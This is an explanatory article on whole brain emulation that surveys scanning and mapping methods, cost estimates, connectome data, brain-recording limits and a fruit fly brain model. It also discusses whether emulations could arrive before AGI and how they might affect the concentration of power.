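# Whole brain emulation: whether it could arrive in time to matter for AI, and whether it would centralise or disperse control

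## What a brain emulation is and what is in dispute

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain, image it down to the connections between its cells, turn the images into a model and run it. A good emulation of a human would remember what the person remembered and could do the work the person did. Since it would be software, its owner could copy it, pause it or run it at a different speed. Earlier writers called the process "uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson calls an emulated human an "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human or any other mammal.

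People disagree about whether emulations could arrive in time to affect the development of artificial intelligence, and about who would hold power in a world with them. Both questions depend partly on how exact a copy of the brain has to be.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the word from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the working of another machine. On their definition a simulation reproduces a system's outputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. They give a formal version. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let g turn the state into outputs O:

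x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it has the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, relabelling the states turns F into f.

A model of a brain would probably fail even the test for simulation if that test were applied strictly. A network of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might well have done.

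A program can imitate a person's words without emulating their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word, on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

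Even a recording far more detailed than a diary might not hold enough information to copy a person. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime of recorded experience contains under 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths spread over some 10²² possible connections. Listing which of those connections exist would take around 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, over ten times the size of the recording. That figure assumes the wiring is random, but brains have a great deal of structure in common. Copying a person from behaviour therefore depends on the shared structure determining most of what the recording leaves out.

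How good does the copy have to be? Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several grades of success:

- a functional emulation, which produces brain-like activity such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep;
- a species-generic emulation, which behaves and learns like a human but like nobody in particular;
- an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of one brain;
- a social role-fit emulation, which can fill a human job and, at the limit, pass for the original among people who knew them.

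They also list consciousness and personal identity, but set both aside. For questions of work and power, the ability to do a job matters most, and an emulation could have that ability whether or not philosophers agreed that it was conscious.

### Scan, translate and run

The standard plan is to chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin sections and image them. The consensus at a 2007 workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom in Oxford was that the images would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. This kind of scanning destroys the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging would not, but the drift of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, more than a hundred times too coarse. Tracing the cells through the images of the sections produces a connectome, a map of the neurons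 in a nervous system and of the synapses, the junctions where they signal to one another.

The second step, translation, turns the static connectome into a working model by giving each neuron and synapse rules for how strongly it responds, how fast, and how it changes with use. This is the least settled part of the plan. Electron microscopes show the shape of cells but very little of the receptors, ion channels and signalling chemicals that determine how a synapse acts, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved problem. They propose recording the activity of the living brain before scanning it, to fit the missing values and then check the model against real behaviour. This is feasible in worms and fish, but in people, recordings of single neurons reach almost none of the brain. The rules would therefore have to come largely from small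 animals, and no one knows yet whether they would hold in human tissue.

In the third step, a computer runs the model moment by moment. The model also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual, since people cut off from sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. Sandberg and Bostrom expected these additions to take a small fraction of the computing power the brain model would need.

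The plan does not require a theory of how thinking works. If certain rhythms in the brain bind perceptions together, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if nobody knows what they are for. But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers need some understanding, at least to judge which data to collect and whether the result is right.

They also ask which capability will mature last, which affects both disputes. If it is computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals will precede human ones, giving society some warning. If it is the interpretation of scans or the modelling of neurons, the computers and microscopes will already exist when someone solves the problem, and a fairly small project could go from simple animals to humans quickly. Money can fix a shortage of scanning capacity or computing power, so in that case governments and large investors would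 have more control over the timing.

### Levels of detail

A model can copy a brain at many levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven, adapting a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Each level from the fourth to the tenth adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents | Rough count for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, without neurons | perhaps 100–1,000 modules |
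| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections |
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by their average activity | 10⁸ groups, 10¹³ connections |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire spikes, and their synapses | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each small segment of a neuron | 10¹⁶ variables |
| 6–7 | Concentrations of chemicals, then of proteins | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ variables |
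| 8–9 | States and positions of protein complexes | 10²⁰–10²¹ variables |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10²⁵ molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | up to about 10²⁶ atoms |

Level 5 models are called compartment models because they divide each neuron into short segments and calculate the electrical state of each. Further down the table, the models need enormously more data and computing but tend to need less theory, because physicists understand molecules far better than anyone understands what a brain region does.

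Emulation requires the brain to have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some practicable level the finer detail stops mattering. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a computer will do from its bits without following the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small disturbances keep growing into large ones. In an informal opinion poll at the 2007 workshop, a small group with an interest in the subject favoured levels 4 to 6, though two participants thought that coarser models might do and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

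In 2025 it was still unclear which biological features an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, neuropeptides and direct electrical junctions between neurons among those that might be necessary, and they think experiments should settle the question. Their "minimal brain emulation" must have a verified connectome, compartment models of neurons, interacting chemical signalling systems and full plasticity, meaning the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns. To count as "whole brain", it must also include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model that met all these requirements would still be only a candidate, because its accuracy would need to be tested.

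Low-fidelity emulation drops most of these requirements. The term covers models that omit much biological detail, or that engineers fit to behaviour and recordings, and that are meant only to be usefully similar to the original. It includes levels 1 to 3 on the scale above and the simplest level 4 models, such as a network of simple spiking neurons whose connections never change. A model of behaviour alone, with no brain data in it, falls beyond the top of the table. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, many of these models are simulations rather than emulations. They deserve attention because they could be much cheaper and arrive much sooner.

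One example is "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", a project proposed at a meeting in Oxfordshire and described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The researchers would film and record a mouse throughout its life, fit an artificial neural network to the recordings, constrained by what is known about brain wiring, and compare the network with the live mouse on new tasks. They would also scan the mouse's connectome as a further check. They estimated the cost at about $10 million. Success would show that a model can predict one mouse's behaviour, but it is much harder to guess how much of a human personality the same method would preserve.

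### The size of the task

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives roughly 300 neurons for the worm *C. elegans*, on the order of 100,000 for a fruit fly and about 70 million for a mouse. A human therefore has around 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. The gap in synapses is about the same, based on an estimate cited by Sandberg and Bostrom that a mouse has 0.1% as many as a human. Anatomists have mapped the whole brain of the worm and of the fly. The largest piece of mouse brain they have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which has about as many neurons as an entire fly.

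### How the question arose

Science fiction had long explored brain emulation before Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to build human-level AI. He expected cheap copying to lower wages while total wealth rose. The 2008 roadmap covered the engineering and deliberately left out such consequences. At that time, Sandberg and Bostrom could present emulation as more predictable than AI, because it was a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending existing methods, whereas there was no clear way to measure how much work AI still required. Over the next fifteen years, AI advanced quickly and emulation slowly. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion and took over related goals from an earlier attempt to simulate a rodent brain, disappointed many, and Foresight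 Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reports that it damaged the field's credibility.

Foresight Institute convened thirty researchers in May 2023 because many people had begun to expect human-level AI sooner. Some hoped that emulations, as copies of humans, would have human values, and that developing them faster would provide a trustworthy form of software intelligence alongside AI systems that might not be. The organisers set three conditions for this strategy: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and the effort must not create new dangers or ethical problems. The participants aimed to review the technology, outline routes to a full emulation, judge how much money and organisation could shorten them, and identify the risks. Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the technical questions in September 2025,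 with far more data than was available in 2008. They estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Their report, like the 2008 roadmap, leaves out the social consequences, so most writing on power and control comes from a separate, more speculative literature.

### The two questions and three meanings of control

The first question is whether emulations, including cheap low-fidelity ones, could exist before or soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether they would change its course. AGI here means AI, not copied from a brain, that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Forecasters define it in several ways, so their dates are not always comparable. An emulation that arrived a year before AGI would change little if it ran too slowly or cost too much to do useful work, while one that arrived shortly after AGI could still matter if people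 had important decisions left to make.

The second question is whether emulation would concentrate power in one unified mind or owner, or spread it across many competing emulations, as Hanson expects. People who disagree about this sometimes use "control" in different senses, of which there are at least three.

One question about control is who owns the scans and the computers, and who may copy an emulation or switch it off. Another is whether copies share aims. A thousand copies of one engineer begin with the same memories and loyalties, but they will have different experiences afterwards and may come to want different things. The last is whether a single agency, such as a government, a company or a group of copies, rules with no rival able to resist it. Bostrom calls this a singleton.

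Concentrated ownership of emulations, cooperation among copies and a single world government do not guarantee one another. One company could own every emulation and make them compete for work. Copies of the same person could work for a hundred rival firms and quietly cooperate. A world government could govern a market of emulations with many owners, much as a state governs firms today. So even if copies would trust one another, it does not follow that they would take over, nor would fierce competition mean that ownership was widely spread.

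The evidence on these questions varies widely in strength. Measurements of real brains show how much researchers can map and record, but not, by themselves, which details a copy may leave out. Experiments with models can test that in a worm or a fly, though success there would not guarantee success with human memory and character. Calculations of running cost give the price of a chosen level of detail but don't test whether that level is the right one. Forecasts combine guesses about all of these. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), for instance, modelled computing needs, funding, scanning and neuroscience together. Such a model can show which assumptions affect the date most, but not whether they are true. There are no emulations to observe, so claims about control rest on strategic, economic and evolutionary arguments. These can work out what would follow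 if minds were cheap to copy and had to compete, but they are open to challenge wherever emulations, their owners or the law might behave differently than assumed.

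## Measurements of real brains

The table lists the main connectomes from Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey, with the size of each and the money or labour it required. Proofreading means correcting by hand the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons through the images.

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | Synapses | Year | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system | 300 | about 5,000 | 1986 | about $16,500 per neuron |
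| Adult fruit fly | Whole brain | about 140,000 | over 50 million | 2024 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Larval zebrafish | Nearly the whole brain, proofreading unfinished | about 100,000 | no final count | imaged 2022 | about $100 per neuron |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, mostly not proofread | about 120,000 | 523 million | 2025 | about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, mostly not proofread | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 2024 | over 3.5 hours of proofreading per neuron |

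John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge spent 15 years mapping the worm's nervous system. Their computer had too little memory for the task, at 64 kilobytes, so they traced the nerve fibres in coloured pen through printed images. They also had to combine pieces of several worms to make the map. Anatomists have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex. Worms have unusually uniform nervous systems, so human brains probably vary much more.

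The mouse and human maps are still mostly drafts made by software. The human sample, taken during epilepsy surgery, is less than a millionth of a brain, and only 104 of its cells had been proofread when the map first came out.

Larger mouse maps are under way. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million brain-mapping programme. As part of it, a team led by the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, plans to image up to 10 mm³ of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole, in five years. A Harvard-led team that includes Google Research is attempting a similar volume of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A change in government funding priorities in early 2025 seems to have affected the Harvard-led project, but the technical work appears to be continuing.

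### Electron microscopy

All the maps in the table come from electron microscopes. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is five times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. Electron microscopes can resolve details smaller than a nanometre.

Researchers first pump chemicals through the brain to fix its structure. They remove it and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out. They then cut the tissue into sections between 30 and 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Alternatively, they image the surface of a block, remove a thin layer with a diamond knife or a beam of ions, and image the new surface. Software aligns the images into a stack, follows the outline of each cell from one image to the next, and marks the synapses. Finally, people proofread the result.

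The fastest instruments split the electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second in bursts, but only 100 to 200 million on average once downtime and changes of sample are included. Zanichelli and colleagues use the upper figure to work out how long a mouse brain would take. A volume of 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels that are 10 nanometres across, so:

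5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

That is 80 scope-years, where a scope-year is one microscope running for a year, so twenty microscopes could finish in four years. Nobody has done this, and the calculation assumes that every microscope runs day and night at the best average speed. The Allen Institute plans a slower pace, with two 91-beam microscopes imaging 10 mm³ in five years, although the team will also spend part of that time developing its methods. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in five years, while simple scaling from the Allen Institute's plan gives about 90.

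### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve enough detail. Researchers take a fixed slice of brain, typically 50 to 70 micrometres thick, and soak it in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue. They loosen the tissue's proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue apart evenly. To expand the slice further, they set it in a second gel and swell it again in a third. They then stain the proteins with fluorescent dyes and image the slice with a standard microscope. In one protocol, which enlarges tissue about 24-fold, the process takes four or five days.

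The best demonstration of mapping so far is LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold to resolve details of roughly 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. They imaged 0.001 mm³ of original tissue in 6.5 hours and traced the neurons with software from electron microscopy. After proofreading, the accuracy was comparable to that of the best electron microscope maps.

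Expansion also shows some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies, proteins that stick to one target, to label markers of excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the same tissue. They then trained a neural network to predict the locations of some of these markers from the structural image alone, and its predictions were accurate on tissue not used in training. This could reduce the number of labels needed in a large scan.

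LICONN's main drawback is speed. It recorded 17 million voxels per second, about a tenth of the average rate of a multi-beam electron microscope, but it used a standard and relatively cheap instrument, and faster optics might close the gap.

### Tracing and barcodes

Tracing is hard because neurons are long and a single mistake can cut one in two or join it to a neighbour. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart, so even a very low error rate per image will break many axons. Damaged or missing sections cause further errors.

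Software for reconstructing neurons has improved quickly. In 2018, people spent an average of 11.2 hours reconstructing each of a small set of fly neurons. FlyWire, the project behind the complete fly brain map, reduced this to 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron. According to Schons's Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain has roughly 6,400 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, so this is about ten mouse neurons an hour.

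Protein barcodes can also limit the damage from tracing errors. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, uses viruses to carry genes for 18 distinct proteins into the neurons of a living mouse. Each neuron takes up a random selection of these genes and makes the corresponding proteins throughout its body and fibres. After expanding the tissue five-fold, researchers stain for a few of the proteins at a time, wash the stains out and repeat. Two fragments with the same combination of proteins probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is missing. In about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, the method matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres and made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it was with a single-colour stain.

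Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give about 262,000 combinations, so each combination would occur in around 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons. A fragment's position would usually show which of those neurons it belonged to. Getting the genes into the cells is a bigger problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood, and a full map would need almost all of them. Barcoding a human brain would be harder still, because the cells have to make the proteins while they are alive, so the person would need to accept gene delivery throughout the brain some time before death.

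### The cost of a mouse brain

According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole project could take 17 years. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five of those years and produce 500 petabytes of images. Schons now believes that 20-fold expansion, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER could allow the job to be done in about five years for $100 million.

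Schons's budget is between 70 and 210 times lower than Wellcome's estimate, and nearly all of the difference is proofreading. Wellcome's estimate works out at $100 to $300 of proofreading per neuron, while Schons's budget allows about $1.40 per neuron for everything, including imaging.

Good evidence supports a large part of this fall. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the latest software brings the cost of proofreading down to about the cost of imaging, at least for volumes of around a cubic millimetre. If that held for the whole brain, Wellcome's total would drop to between $400 million and $600 million. To reach $100 million, both imaging and proofreading would then have to become several times cheaper.

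PATHFINDER may be too slow for that. At 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, 500 mm³ would take about 7.4 million hours. If those are hours of human work, then even at $20 an hour, wages would come to almost $150 million, more than Schons's entire budget. If most of the time is computer time, the cost could be much lower.

Imaging costs are also uncertain. Wellcome's figure implies that a microscope costs $230 to $340 an hour to run. Zanichelli and colleagues put the current cost of advanced electron microscopes at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, so Wellcome must have expected a dedicated facility to be far more efficient. Expansion microscopy could avoid this expense. At LICONN's speed, imaging a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years, or five years on 74 ordinary microscopes. But nobody has shown that high expansion, barcoding and automatic tracing work together across a whole brain.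 E11 Bio expanded its sample five-fold rather than twenty-fold, and the sample was about 45,000 times smaller than a mouse brain.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, shows the cost of mapping a brain falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. This trend needs some care because it compares different animals. A larval zebrafish has about 800 cubic micrometres of brain per neuron, an eighth as much as a mouse. More tissue takes longer to image and trace, so a cost per neuron achieved in fish will not carry over directly to mice. On present evidence, mapping a mouse brain for less than $1 billion looks plausible, but doing it for $100 million depends on several methods improving together.

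### Scanning a human brain

LICONN's speed gives a starting point for estimating the size of a human scan. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one microscope could image:

(8,760 ÷ 6.5) × 0.001 mm³ ≈ 1.3 mm³ per scope-year

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million mm³, so imaging it would take around 900,000 microscope-years. If the calculation for the mouse is scaled up by volume, electron microscopes would need about 190,000 microscope-years, which would cost around $1.7 trillion at $1,000 an hour.

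Faster optics could make expansion microscopy far more practical. ExA-SPIM, a microscope that lights up a thin sheet of tissue and photographs the whole sheet at once, records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times as many as LICONN. If it could image tissue prepared like LICONN's at full speed, the total imaging time would fall from 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. Each microscope costs between $175,000 and $250,000, so the roughly 16,000 needed to finish in one year would cost $2.8–4 billion. Finishing in ten years would take about 1,600, if they lasted that long.

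This estimate depends on a combination of speed and resolution that does not exist yet. With four-fold expansion, ExA-SPIM resolves 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve this to roughly 60 and 190 nanometres, still three or four times too coarse. Matching LICONN would take either 50-fold expansion or a sharper lens that did not slow the microscope down. Researchers have expanded fly brains more than 40-fold, but Zanichelli and colleagues list doing the same in adult mouse brain among the projects still to be done. They also mention a new lens for ExA-SPIM that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with moderate expansion, which is close to the resolution needed but still slightly too coarse.

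A human brain expanded 16-fold in each dimension would fill about 4,900 litres, and technicians would have to slice, stain and handle all of it as well as image it. Each extra round of staining would mean imaging the tissue again. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill 2 to 2.8 billion one-terabyte disks. Compression has shrunk electron microscope images by as much as 128 times without spoiling the tracing of neurons, and the same ratio here would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes.

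Proofreading a map of the whole human brain by hand would take 300 billion hours at 3.5 hours per neuron, and would still take 18 billion at PATHFINDER's rate. Such a map therefore requires tracing software whose output people almost never need to check.

Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome was much more optimistic. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, he said that every synapse in a human brain could be scanned within a year for less than $100 million. Spread over 16,000 microscope-years, that would be about $6,000 per microscope-year, a small fraction of the price of a microscope. Achieving this would require a method much faster than any described here.

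The SYNAPSE collaboration, a group of research centres in Asia and the Pacific, plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays and can already image 1 mm³ per minute. Its planned resolution of 300 nanometres is fine enough to show where cells lie and where long fibres run, but too coarse to show synapses.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Electron microscopes miss most of the receptors at a synapse and often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, which are only about 2 nanometres wide. Expansion microscopy can help detect both. Researchers have used repeated staining to map more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain, though only in small samples.

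At the Foresight Institute workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet argued that the other speakers had overlooked glia, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Glia take part in computation and change their structure over time, but researchers have few models of what they compute. An electron microscope captures their shape, but it is difficult to know how to use that information.

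The best evidence that wiring is not enough comes from the worm. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often took different routes from those expected from the connectome, because neurons were also communicating outside their synapses. They do this by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. Many of the fast responses in the experiment depended on the packets in which neurons store these molecules.

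Biologists have found over 300 neuropeptides in the worm and matched peptides with receptors in 461 pairings. In principle, someone could use these pairings to add a second, chemical network to the wiring map, but they would need to know which cells release each peptide, which cells can detect it, how far it travels and how long it lasts. Some peptides act within seconds and others over hours.

The problem may be worse in the worm than in humans, because the worm relies heavily on this kind of signalling and many of its neurons respond in a graded way rather than firing spikes as most human neurons do. But mammals have many neuropeptides too. Studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

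A connectome is also a single snapshot, since nobody can scan the same brain again a day later to see which synapses have changed. Researchers have to study plasticity in other ways, and Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the field still largely cannot track it reliably at this level of detail.

### Recording living brains

Recordings of living brains could fill some of these gaps. The most common method for recording large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. A microscope films the glow. The signal is slow, so it blurs together spikes that come close in time. Electrodes can detect every spike, but only from neurons near them. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to electrical changes.

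| Animal and method | Neurons recorded at once | Share of the total | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | about 150 | half | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 70,000–80,000 | about 70–80% | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 25,000–33,000 | 25–33% | over 200 |
| Mouse, calcium | up to 1 million | about 1% | 2 |
| Mouse, electrodes | up to a few thousand | under 0.01% | enough to detect each spike |
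| Human, electrodes | about 100 | about a billionth | enough to detect each spike |

No one has recorded every neuron and every spike in any animal's brain, not even the worm's. The zebrafish voltage recording comes closest to combining coverage with speed, but it was made in a single fish. Researchers have imaged the whole fly brain 28 times a second, though not sharply enough to separate individual neurons. They first had to remove some of the fly's air-filled breathing tubes, which run through the brain and scatter light.

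In every species, even the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life. Most large recordings require holding the animal's head still, which prevents much of its normal behaviour. In freely moving mice, a miniature microscope can record only about a thousand neurons at a time.

Mammal brains are harder to record from because their tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out individual cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. That reaches the surface layers of a mouse's brain, but a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Zanichelli and colleagues consider recording from all of a mouse's neurons infeasible with any current or easily foreseeable technology. Calcium imaging also requires genetic changes that are not an option in people. The human figure in the table comes from patients who had a probe in their brains for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery.

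Even without that limit, a complete recording of a mouse brain would be somewhere between 33 and 55 years away if past trends continued. Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, counting at most 200 per second. On this scale, the best calcium recordings of mice score about 2 million, and a complete recording would score 14 billion, 7,000 times more. They report that the capacity of recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a slower rate for data collection, about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

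Scanning doesn't face the same barrier, because fixed tissue can be sliced and imaged for as long as necessary. Researchers will therefore probably have complete maps of mammalian brains long before they have complete recordings, and will have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure. Learning to do this requires both kinds of data from the same animal. For the mouse cortex map, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse over almost 20 hours before slicing the tissue. Another group recorded over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected that fish's wiring map to be ready in about a year.

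## Experiments with models built from brain wiring

A complete wiring map lets researchers test how much of an animal's behaviour they can predict from its connections. They build a model with one simulated neuron for each real one, connect the neurons according to the map, and compare the model with living animals. The fruit fly offers the best test so far because its brain map is complete and biologists can switch individual types of neuron on or off in a living fly to check the model's predictions.

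### The worm

Anatomists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the animal faithfully. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* names OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the worm's 302 neurons, as a forerunner of today's fly models. The most advanced worm model is now the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's BAAIWorm, which joins a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces basic crawling. The model's connection strengths never change, so it cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm.

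The worm's wiring map omits the strengths of its synapses and the chemical signals that travel outside them, so modellers have to guess these values or fit them to recordings. Whether the model crawls is a weak test of their choices, because many different settings might produce crawling.

### How the fly model works

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a fly's brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are among the simplest models of cells that fire spikes. Input from other neurons raises a model neuron's voltage, which constantly drains back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires.

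Two equations describe this:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it is receiving. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds and leaks, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, its spike changes g in every neuron it connects to by an amount w:

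w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

If many excitatory synapses onto a resting neuron become active at the same instant, the input g jumps, but it fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 16% of the jump. The threshold is 7 mV above the resting level, so it takes about 160 synapses acting together to make the neuron fire, or fewer acting repeatedly.

The wiring map supplies the number of synapses. The sign depends on the neuron's transmitter (the chemical it releases), which software predicts from electron microscope images. Shiu and colleagues counted neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory (+1) and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory (−1). They also counted dopamine, serotonin and octopamine neurons as excitatory, but acknowledge that the model represents these poorly.

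They took the electrical values from earlier experiments and models and adjusted only the 0.275 mV, which they chose so that a strong taste of sugar would drive one motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum firing rate. With only one adjustable number, they had little room to tune the model until it gave the right answers. Other modellers have trained networks with fly wiring to perform a task, which in one case meant adjusting 734 numbers.

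The model treats all neurons as identical apart from their connections. It ignores their shapes, the electrical junctions between them, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time.

### What the accuracy figure counts

Most of the tests concern feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second, and MN9 responded strongly in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 versions, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

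The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. For each type, the researchers bred flies in which red light activated those neurons, and watched whether the flies lifted their proboscis. They then activated the same neurons in the model at 50 spikes per second.

| | Live flies extended the proboscis | Live flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
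| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of the types don't cause proboscis extension, so predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension, with only one false positive.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the 106 from the feeding region, accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of 58. Some of these 58 were about things nobody knew beforehand. For example, earlier research had linked a group of taste neurons to an attraction to low concentrations of salt. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and live flies responded the same way.

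Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in a fly's antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model also predicted that the first group would activate this neuron strongly and the second would not, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. The synapse counts alone would not have revealed such a large difference.

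Press accounts often give the model's accuracy as 95%. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that employs Shiu, announced that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Human Progress reposted the announcement, and Futurism repeated the figure. The paper gives no such figure for motor behaviour in general. The 95% might come from the 101 correct results out of 106, but the overall accuracy was 91%.

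Neither figure measures how closely the model's activity matches a fly's from moment to moment. The simulations lasted one second, and the predictions were mostly about whether a neuron responds or a movement occurs. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

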